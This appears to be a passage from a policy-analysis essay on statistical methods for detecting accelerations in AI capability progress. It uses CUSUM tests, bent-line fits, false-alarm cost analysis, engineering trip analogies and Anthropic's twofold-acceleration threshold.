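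Even with shared data, a developer could submit a weaker checkpoint or wait three months. To prevent this, outsiders need to see unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. Anthropic says it will give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could list every large training run with its dates and choose which checkpoints to test. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and give a model a short round of extra training to bring out abilities the developer may have hidden.

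Access is of limited use to the public if evaluators can't report what they find. According to dprkay, METR was allowed to share almost none of the data behind its AECI chart. Developers are reluctant to publish such figures partly because competitors could use them to see how far along a developer is. An evaluator could avoid this problem by publishing only the ratio of the new slope to the old one. That ratio is enough for an acceleration rule and reveals little about how capable the model is.

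## Telling a real acceleration from noise

If an evaluator reports that a developer's new slope is 1.8 times the old one, progress may have sped up, or the latest model may have scored a little high and the one before it a little low. If each score has a random error of about 1.5 points, the gain between two models has an error of about 2.1 points. That error changes the slope by 2.1 points a year if the models were released a year apart, but by about 25 points a year if they were released a month apart.

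Statisticians call this problem change detection. Some methods estimate whether and when the slope of an existing series changed. Others monitor a series as new data arrive and raise an alarm once the evidence of a change is strong enough.

### A line with one bend

The simplest model of an acceleration is a straight line that bends once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If an analyst knew T, fitting the line would be routine. Usually nobody does, so the analyst has to search for it. Epoch AI did this for the ECI in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025:

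1. Keep only the models that set a new record, which left 17.
2. Pick a candidate break date, fit the bent line, and add up the squared errors.
3. Repeat this for 5,000 candidate dates and keep the one with the smallest total.
4. Fit a straight line to the same 17 points and check whether the bent line is better by enough to justify its two extra constants.
5. Resample the data many times and repeat the analysis, to see how much the answer varies.

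The best date was April 8, 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. For the fourth step, Epoch AI used two standard scores, one of which is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + q × ln(n)

where n is the number of points, q is the number of constants, and lower is better. With 17 points, two extra constants add 5.7 to the score. The bent line reduced the squared error by about 40%, which lowered the score by about 9, so it won by 3.4 points. In 2,000 resampled datasets it won about 80% of the time by this measure.

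That is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but the resampling left its size and date uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A developer with a twofold threshold could not have known whether progress had crossed it, even with 20 months of data after the estimated break.

Searching for the break date also makes a break look more convincing than it is. Random scatter often produces a slight bend somewhere, and an analyst who tries thousands of dates will find it. Ordinary significance tables are valid only if the analyst chose the date in advance. A fairer check is to simulate many series with the same scatter but no break, run the full search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement in fit at least as large as the one in the real data.

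The method has a further weakness as a trigger. Epoch AI left out the first and last 10% of the dates because a line through one or two points at the edge can take almost any slope. In a four-year series with evenly spaced models, this would exclude the latest five months, the months a developer most wants to know about.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control, where engineers wanted to notice quickly when a machine had drifted. It keeps a running total of how far each new gain exceeds the expected one:

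new total = max(0, old total + gain − expected gain − allowance)

The allowance is a small amount subtracted from the running total at each update so that chance variation does not build up. A common choice is half the extra gain the test should detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long slow period can't hide a later acceleration. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

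Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter, and each normally gains 4 points over the last, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The developer wants to detect a doubling to 8 points, so the allowance is 2 points and each quarter adds its gain minus 6 to the running total. The alarm height is 8 points, and the underlying rate of progress doubles from the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | Gain | Gain minus 6 | Running total |
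|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 9 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth quarter of faster progress. A higher alarm height would make false alarms rarer and this delay longer. Statisticians describe the trade with the average run length, the average number of observations until the alarm sounds. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change. For this developer, standard approximations give the following figures, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one quarter to the next:

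| Alarm height | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10 years | 13 months |
| 12 points | 30 years | 19 months |
| 16 points | 84 years | 25 months |
| 20 points | 230 years | 31 months |

Each extra 4 points of height adds six months to the delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to roughly a third. At the lowest height, the average wait for a false alarm is 10 years, but the chance of one within the first two years is still a little under one in five.

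An acceleration rule that used only the latest quarter and triggered above 8 points would detect a doubling sooner, after six months on average, but it would also raise a false alarm about every 19 months. Better measurement helps more than any choice of alarm height. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 4, an alarm height of 4 points would cut the delay to about eight months, with a false alarm less than once in 60 years.

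### Why capability data are difficult

A factory can measure thousands of parts before it sets an alarm, but the ECI record changed hands only 17 times in four years, and a single developer's models provide even less data. A standard deviation estimated from 13 gains is typically wrong by about a fifth. If the true standard deviation in the example were 5 points instead of 4, the alarm height of 16 points would produce a false alarm every 22 years instead of every 84.

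Irregular release dates also make acceleration harder to tell from noise. The expected gain grows with the interval between models but the measurement error does not, so closely spaced releases provide little information about the rate of progress. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore prepared its data in four ways, including drawing straight lines between successive records, and found that its main conclusions held in all four.

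The errors are rarely independent either. If a model scores too high, its gain looks too large and the next model's looks too small, and these errors partly cancel in a running total. A benchmark that happens to suit several successive models instead pushes the total up quarter after quarter. Developers and evaluators also have to replace benchmarks as models outgrow them, and changing tests partway through a series can itself create a bend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the problem is getting worse.

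Analysts usually look at the chart before they test for an acceleration. If they notice a kink in early 2024 and then test for a break at that date, they are using the same data twice. Being able to choose the measure, company and starting year gives them more chances to find a spurious break. Epoch AI limited these choices in its 2026 report by deciding beforehand to judge curves mainly on how well they forecast the following six months. A developer can go further and write down the baseline, the expected noise and the trigger threshold before the next model exists.

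### Fifty tests at every checkpoint

A developer watching a training run faces the same problem many times over. Suppose it runs 50 independent tests at each checkpoint, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

Over a run with 15 tested checkpoints, the developer should expect seven or eight false alarms. Real tests overlap, so the chance at each checkpoint is probably lower than 40%. But overlap also means false alarms tend to come in groups, and five coding tests that jump for one shared reason look like stronger evidence of acceleration than they are.

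The textbook correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.02% for each. This brings the chance of a false alarm back to 1% per checkpoint, but it makes real gains much harder to detect. A test with a 1% error rate requires a result 2.3 standard deviations above normal, and the corrected test requires 3.5. A real gain of 3 standard deviations would exceed the first threshold 75% of the time and the second only 29%.

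Repeating the test works better. If the developer keeps the 1% rate and confirms each alarm on fresh questions, the chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to about 0.5% per checkpoint, and the developer still catches 56% of real gains. The second test has to be independent of the first and takes extra time. It can't correct an error that affects both tests, such as training data that resembles the whole benchmark.

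### The break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, METR applied the bent-line method to the losses that OpenAI had just published. Cotra and Denain had losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They plotted each model at its release date and fitted two connected lines, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The break came in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

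The ratio is less precise than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR puts the recent slope at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because its denominator, the slope before 2026, is small. If the loss had actually fallen by 0.039 a year before 2026, the same recent slope would be only four times as steep.

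Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measuring loss on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Every model was tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard or easy sample would have affected them all similarly and is unlikely to have caused the bend. A growing share of code in the training data is a more likely cause, since it would favour newer models. OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. An uncorrected change could still have made the earlier slope look too flat if the new tokenizer packed more text into each token, which would have raised the loss per token.

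The numbers could be correct without research having sped up, if delayed research reached OpenAI's models all at once. gw argues for this explanation because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and because the break coincides with Spud, a model from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in much the same way. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a large run of three to four months, and considers this the default explanation.

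The published losses fit that account reasonably well. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, or about 0.06 a year, so averaging the stall and the recovery together removes most of the break. Anthropic's losses also fit the account. Techkoll reports METR's view that they too seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's unusually flat curve before 2026 may explain part of the difference. Nine months of data can't settle the question, but if gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon return to falling more slowly, and if AI is speeding up the research itself, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster.

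The capability indices show no matching break, which is another puzzle. METR saw none in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), and Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026 show none either. The ECI record in June was 162.5, within a point of a straight line through the records since September 2024, and no newer model had beaten it by August.

In a note on December 5, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, such as by reasoning for longer. Progress in this skill raises benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. At OpenAI, the balance between this kind of progress and progress in pretraining has shifted over time. To use invented numbers, an index might gain 12 points a year from better use of tokens and 2 from pretraining,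 and later 4 and 10. The contribution from pretraining would grow fivefold while the total stayed at 14.

The explanation is consistent with the rise of reasoning models at nearly constant loss. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is correct, a trigger based on loss would have fired in 2026 in response to a real change in how OpenAI's models improve, without any acceleration in the finished models' capabilities.

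### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* is the most careful test of an earlier break. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, forecast the later data, added one more observation, and repeated the process. It judged the curves by how well they forecast rather than how well they fitted past data, because curves that fit noise usually forecast badly.

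Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contained both a jump and an acceleration. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, which left the exact growth rate unclear.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the series included only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test had little power to detect a break. The three measures that did accelerate all largely concern programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, so they are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three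 results out of four would suggest.

METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time changed gradually. In March 2025 it put the doubling time at about seven months. It noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five months, but only six models supported the faster figure. Early in 2026, METR released a revised test that added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. On that test, the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

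The tasks had changed along with the models, so the revision itself may have created the speed-up. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), gives some reassurance about the slope. It allowed for uncertainty in the human working times behind the test. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could still change the slope. This could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

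| Series | Estimated start of the change | Analysis | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, first sign | Early 2024 | March 2025, with six models | About 14 |
| Time horizon, revised estimate | Early 2024 | Early 2026 | About 24 |
| ECI, bent line | April 2024 | Data to December 2025 | 20 |
| Four measures, forecasting test | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 |
| OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 |

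Estimated start dates differ by several months even for the same acceleration. Epoch AI's bent line places the change in the ECI's trend five months before the first reasoning models came out, while its later analysis links the change to those models. Anthropic's more recent acceleration took a similar time to confirm. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) appeared about a year after the estimated start.

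### What the delay means for an early trigger

These delays partly reflect when people chose to look. OpenAI had its own losses for months before outsiders saw them, and nobody ran a formal alarm on the ECI in 2024. A test running at the time could have been much faster. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis includes a 90% prediction interval around the trend for models without reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the top of that interval was about 139 points, and o1 scored 142.7. A surprise rule set at the top of the interval would have fired then, three months after the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which had scored inside the interval.

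Hindsight makes this example look easier than it was, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to data that ran until February 2025 and knew which models to count as reasoning models. The alarm also would not have shown whether o1 was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Answering that requires estimating the slope of the trend, which takes time. With four evenly spaced models whose scores scatter by 2 points around the trend, the standard error of the slope is about 2.7 points a year if the models span a year and 5.4 if they span six months. To offset that doubling, the developer would need roughly four times as many models in the six months.

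A doubling in the rate of progress is easier to detect when progress is already fast, because it adds more points a year. The trend since September 2024 rises by about 14 points a year. In June 2026, the top of Epoch AI's interval was 5 points above that trend line, or about four months of progress at that rate. If the slope had doubled that month, the expected score would have risen above the interval in mid-November, five months later. The earlier doubling, from about 8 points a year to 15, would have taken longer to stand out from the same noise.

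Capability keeps rising while a developer waits to confirm an acceleration. In the 20 months between the ECI's estimated break and the end of Epoch AI's data, the faster slope added about 12 points more than the old one would have, equal to 17 months of progress at the old pace. Capability would rise further while the developer responded. A rule that waits for a confirmed change of slope is therefore likely to act after much of the extra progress has happened, and a level trigger might well fire first. To act early, a developer would have to respond to a single surprising model, before anyone can tell whether the trend has changed, and accept some false alarms.

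## What false alarms and missed alarms cost

How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on what it does when an alarm sounds and on what could happen if it did nothing. A simple rule compares the two:

act if p × H > C

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when p exceeds C / H, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that acting would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of acting, which the developer pays whether or not the alarm is real. If a response costs $1 million and would avoid $100 million of harm, acting is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the response costs $50 million, the chance has to be more than 50%.

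H is the full damage that a dangerous model could do, multiplied by the chance that it would happen without a response and by the share of it that the response prevents. H shrinks the later the alarm comes, because a late response prevents less of the damage. For example, halting a run after thieves have copied the model prevents very little.

### Why most alarms would be false

People tend to overestimate p. Suppose that 1 tested checkpoint in 200 contains a dangerous jump, and that a test catches 90% of these jumps but also raises an alarm at 5% of harmless checkpoints. Over 2,000 checkpoints, the results would be roughly as follows:

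| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous jump | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No dangerous jump | 100 | 1,890 | 1,990 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, or about 8%, because harmless checkpoints are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The test is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 8% and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 in 1,900.

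The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Before the test, the odds that a jump is dangerous are 1 to 199. An alarm multiplies those odds by 18, which is the 90% detection rate divided by the 5% false-alarm rate. Catching every dangerous jump would raise the multiplier only to 20, and 9% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would make 31% of alarms real.

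The rate of 1 in 200 is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If dangerous jumps occurred at 1 checkpoint in 20, nearly half of the alarms would be real, but if they occurred at 1 in 2,000, fewer than 1% would be. A developer might reasonably assume a higher rate just after changing its training method than in the middle of a routine run, and so take the same alarm more seriously.

### What a false alarm costs

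The most visible cost is idle computing power. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If a run costs $500 million and lasts 100 days, a two-week halt idles $70 million of computing. Switching the chips off would save little of that, because energy accounted for only 2 to 6% of development costs in an older Epoch AI breakdown. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67% and research staff for 29 to 49%.

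The developer can recover much of the loss by using the chips for something else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, and a developer could do some of this work on the chips freed by a halted run.

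Stopping all work would cost far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $110 million a day. Two weeks of complete idleness would waste about $1.5 billion. This spending is growing fourfold every year.

Staff also have to set other work aside to investigate, and a delayed release means lost sales. At the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, rivals would gain half a point during a two-week delay, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error, and 3.5 points during a three-month delay. This also matters to the public if the rival that takes the lead is less careful.

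False alarms also weaken the policy. If 8% of alarms are real, there is a 43% chance that the first ten will all be false, and by then many staff will probably doubt the eleventh. After several needless halts, managers will want a higher threshold. They may be right, but they would want the same change if the threshold were correct and the developer had been unlucky.

### What a missed or late alarm costs

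When a rate trigger misses a jump, a level trigger may still catch the model later, so the miss often just delays detection. The delay matters little if the model is far below the dangerous level. Near that level, the developer could release the model, or thieves could steal it, before safeguards are in place. The developer cannot take back weights that someone else has copied, whereas it can restart a run that was halted by a false alarm.

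No one can reliably estimate such harm, but the rule shows how large it would have to be to justify halting. Suppose a two-week halt costs $100 million, including the $70 million in idle computing and $30 million for staff time and the delayed release. If 8% of alarms are real, halting at every alarm is worthwhile if each halt for a real alarm avoids more than $1.2 billion of harm.

Suppose a dangerous jump has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, and a halt prevents half of the expected damage. H is then $2.5 billion, and the developer should halt. If the chance of disaster is 2%, H is $1 billion, and the developer should not halt. Experts' estimates of this chance could easily differ by more than the gap between 2% and 5%, so a costly response to a single alarm is hard to defend or to rule out.

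The developer's calculation will also differ from the public's, because the developer pays for nearly every false alarm, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear a tenth of the $2.5 billion, it would halt only when the alarm had at least a 40% chance of being real. If it counted everyone's losses, a 4% chance would be enough to justify halting. A developer that decides what to do only after the alarm has sounded is therefore likely to wait too long.

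### Heat detectors and reactors

Engineers have used rate triggers for decades and design them to deal with both false and missed alarms. A rate-of-rise heat detector sounds an alarm when the air warms by about 12 to 15 degrees Fahrenheit a minute, whatever the starting temperature. Instrumentation Tools' *Rate-of-rise Heat detectors Operation* describes a version that compares a sensor exposed to the fire's heat with another that follows the room's temperature. It can detect a fire while the room is still fairly cool, but it may miss one that develops slowly, so many detectors also contain an element that responds to a fixed temperature.

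The trade magazine Electrical Contractor warns against installing rate-of-rise detectors next to air-conditioning vents. When the cooling switches off, the air quickly warms back to normal, and the detector reacts as it would to a fire. For rooms that don't suit these detectors, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Rate Compensated Heat Detectors* (2012) suggests a type that responds when the surrounding air reaches a set temperature.

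Nuclear reactors have more elaborate protection. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a reactor that shuts down, or trips, if its power rises too quickly. A rapid rise suggests that a control rod has shot out of the core. Four separate channels measure the power, and each compares the current value with a delayed copy of itself:

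signal = current power − delayed power

The NRC's *Reactor Trip System instrumentation* gives one plant's limit for this signal as 6.3% of full power, with a delay set by a time constant of at least two seconds. If power rises steadily, the delayed copy trails by the rate of rise times the time constant. With a two-second constant, a sudden jump of more than 6.3 percentage points exceeds the limit at once, but a steady rise exceeds it only if it is faster than about 3.2 points a second. A slow climb would never set off this trip, so the reactor also has a level trip at 109% of full power.

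To limit false alarms, the designers chose rate limits that normal changes in operation do not reach, and they set the reactor to trip only if at least two of the four channels agree. At 103% of full power, well before the level trip, a milder response stops operators and automatic controls from withdrawing the control rods any further. A single channel can trigger this response because a mistake there does so little harm.

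Operators also reconsider whether they need a given trip. A filing released by the NRC (2008) describes the Watts Bar plant's plan to delete its trip for rapid falls in power. The plant committed to showing by analysis that it could cope with dropped control rods, which cause such falls.

### Britain's power cut of August 2019

False alarms made a real emergency worse on Britain's electricity grid. Many small generators have relays that disconnect them if the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, changes too quickly. A fast change can mean that a generator has been cut off from the main grid, and it could then endanger people near the equipment it keeps live.

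Ofgem, the energy regulator, reconstructed the events in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). Lightning struck a transmission line, and within about a second an offshore wind farm, a steam turbine and some small generators had stopped supplying more than 1,130 megawatts (MW). The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, the limit on many older relays, and another 350 to 430 MW of small generators disconnected. The relays had responded to a real, fast change, but a shortage of power had caused it, and the generators were not isolated from the grid.

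The false trips made the shortage worse, raising the total loss to about 1,500 MW when the grid operator had backup for only 1,000 MW. Without them, the backup would still have fallen short, but by about 130 MW instead of about 500 MW. After further losses, automatic systems cut off 1.15 million customers to stabilise the grid.

Some alarms were also hard to reset. A group of trains had a level trigger that shut them down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of them needed a technician to visit before they could move again. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes, but the railways cancelled 371 services.

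Four days before the power cut, the regulator, Ofgem, had approved a looser limit for existing small generators. *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2019) raised the limit to 1 Hz per second, eight times the old setting on the most sensitive relays, and added a half-second delay. The old limit had once been reasonable, but the grid had since lost much of its inertia, the stored energy of heavy rotating machinery that slows changes in frequency. Ordinary disturbances could therefore exceed the old limit.

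The grid operator spent £143.6 million in the 2018/19 financial year to keep the frequency from changing fast enough to cause false trips under the old relay settings. Adjusting the relays cost far less. According to National Grid ESO's *Window One Report*, the first round of changes covered 4,352 MW of generators for about £6 million in payments to their owners.

The looser limit increased the risk of missing a generator that was actually isolated. Ofgem accepted this after a Strathclyde University study found the extra risk acceptable. Ofgem also decided to remove a second type of relay, which reacted to sudden shifts in voltage, because it often misfired and was bad at detecting isolation.

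The process took about nine years, from the industry working group's first meeting in June 2013 to September 2022, the deadline that Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* gives for existing generators. An AI developer that took that long to correct a bad threshold would have applied it to many generations of models.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

China's stock market circuit breaker shows how a trigger can change the behaviour it monitors. From January 4, 2016, a fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies suspended trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The first threshold was tighter than the one in the United States. MIT Sloan notes that the circuit breaker tripped on two of its first four days. DW reported that on January 7 the index reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed. The regulator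 suspended the system that evening.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", according to Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. As the index approached a limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed the index down faster. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same effect from a model of rational investors and presents market data that support it. It also finds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

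Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in China in 2016, but *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts delayed price adjustments and added volatility. This may be partly because the two limits were so close together. The 15-minute pause also gave investors little new information, so they had no reason to stop selling when it ended.

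### What AI developers can borrow

A developer could copy the relays' half-second delay by acting only after fast progress has lasted for some time. This would filter out brief errors, but the time scales are much less favourable. Half a second was short compared with the minute or so that the grid took to start cutting off customers. A developer may have to wait months for another data point, while capability keeps rising.

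Requiring more than one test to raise an alarm is more promising. Suppose a developer had four independent tests, each with the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, and responded when at least two raised an alarm. The developer would catch 99.6% of dangerous jumps and get a false alarm at only 1.4% of harmless checkpoints. About 26% of the alarms would be real, up from 8%.

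Real tests are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. In the British power cut, the steam turbine shut down because its three speed sensors disagreed, and the grid lost a healthy generator. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the fault on the grid had disturbed the sensors' readings. A developer needs tests of different kinds, and should decide beforehand what to do if they disagree.

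Reactor engineers know which accident a rapid rise in power suggests and can calculate how the core will behave. A rapid rise on a capability index is harder to interpret, because it could come from a new training method, better tools, contaminated data or AI that speeds up research, and each calls for a different response. Developers also have few past events from which to set a threshold, probably no more than two clear accelerations. Ofgem criticised Britain's grid operator for basing one part of its model of the relay limit on only eight events, and said it should have used a much larger and more recent sample.

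The normal pace of AI progress is also less stable than a grid's normal frequency of 50 Hz. The grid lost inertia over about a decade, but the ECI's rate of growth nearly doubled in 2024. A trigger set in 2023 at 12 points a year, about one and a half times the usual pace at the time, would since have fired on ordinary progress. Like investors, developers can also see the limit coming and change their behaviour, for instance by delaying a release.

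Developers could do more to test their alarms. Reactor technicians check the rate trip by feeding a rapidly changing signal into one channel at a time. Similarly, a developer could train a copy of a checkpoint on a harmless skill that the model lacks, mix the copy in with ordinary checkpoints, and see whether the alarm detects it. Repeating this many times would measure how often the alarm detects planted jumps, though jumps that arise naturally may look different.

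### A cheap first response

The reactor's milder response at 103% of full power suggests a way to handle false alarms. A developer can respond to the first alarm with an extra evaluation and halt its training run only if the evaluation confirms the jump.

This example uses the same 2,000 checkpoints with ten dangerous jumps. A halt costs $100 million. An extra evaluation costs $1 million, catches 90% of real jumps and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. The last row of the table uses a more sensitive first alarm, which catches 98% of dangerous jumps but also fires at 20% of harmless checkpoints.

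| Rule | Extra evaluations | Halts | Jumps caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at every alarm | 0 | 109 | 9.0 | $10.9 billion |
| Evaluate, then halt if confirmed | 109 | 13 | 8.1 | $1.4 billion |
| Sensitive alarm, evaluate, then halt if confirmed | 408 | 29 | 8.8 | $3.3 billion |

Adding the evaluation cuts the cost by almost 90% but misses about one more dangerous jump. Halting at every alarm would be better only if catching that jump prevented more than about $10 billion of harm. The sensitive alarm makes up most of this loss in detection for less than a third of the cost of halting every time. It is worth the extra money over the ordinary alarm followed by an evaluation if each additional jump it catches prevents more than about $2.6 billion of harm.

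Only 2.4% of the sensitive alarms are real. If a timely halt avoids $2.5 billion of harm, halting at every alarm is worthwhile only if at least 4% are real, so the sensitive alarm would not justify an immediate halt. An extra evaluation is worthwhile even if only about 0.28% are real. A developer can therefore accept far more false alarms for each real one when the first response is cheap.

The evaluation has to provide new information, which the 15-minute pause in China did not, so it should use fresh questions and, if possible, a different kind of test. Until the results arrive, the developer can restrict access to the new checkpoint and postpone its use inside the company. These steps are much less disruptive than stopping the run. A later section covers the longer pauses that some developers have adopted.

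With the sensitive alarm, about one checkpoint in five would need an extra evaluation, and staff could come to treat these evaluations as a formality. To guard against this, the developer could start each evaluation automatically and write down beforehand which result leads to a halt. The developer could also halt if the evaluation isn't finished by a set date, so that nobody can avoid a halt by delaying the evaluation.

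## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold and METR's assessment

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its initial public offering that it had met a threshold in its scaling policy. The threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so it is an acceleration rule with k = 2 and the added condition that AI causes the speedup. This is the fullest test of a rate trigger so far. Before the announcement, Anthropic had reworded the rule, assessed itself against it in several documents, and let METR staff examine the evidence for eleven weeks.

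### How the wording changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into one for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and another for models that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described the second kind of model as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

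Readers pointed out that the twofold-acceleration threshold was ambiguous. It could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, version 3.1 of the policy specified the first meaning. Anthropic called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but the two meanings set very different limits.

Progress in software depends both on researchers and on R&D compute, the computing power they use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

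software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stays the same, doubling every researcher's output multiplies software progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. A threshold set at doubled productivity would therefore have fired much earlier than one set at doubled progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic can reach the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also reach it through a faster pace of progress, under these conditions:

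1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline.
2. The comparison covers two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
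4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Replacing the years 2018 to 2024 with the fastest earlier stretch can make the threshold much harder to reach. For example, the industry's ECI slope rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in 2024, so 1.9 times the later rate is about 3.5 times the earlier one. The choice of years matters less for Anthropic's own models, which show no break in 2024. A policy therefore has to specify both whose history and which years to use. Otherwise, the same evidence could give a ratio just under the threshold or far above it.

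### Slopes in system cards

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. Anthropic's assessments in early 2026 were not based on the rate of capability gains.

Anthropic's risk report that month relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. A rate trigger addresses this case, because AI could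 double the pace of progress while people still do part of the work.

By the autumn, Anthropic was including estimates of the acceleration in its system cards, which report its tests of each new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku, a smaller model. METR's figure of 1.9 came from a series that included more unreleased models. In the calculation described earlier, Anterola and colleagues had obtained 2.66 from a line between just two models, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. With more models in the series, the ratio was no longer clearly above 2.

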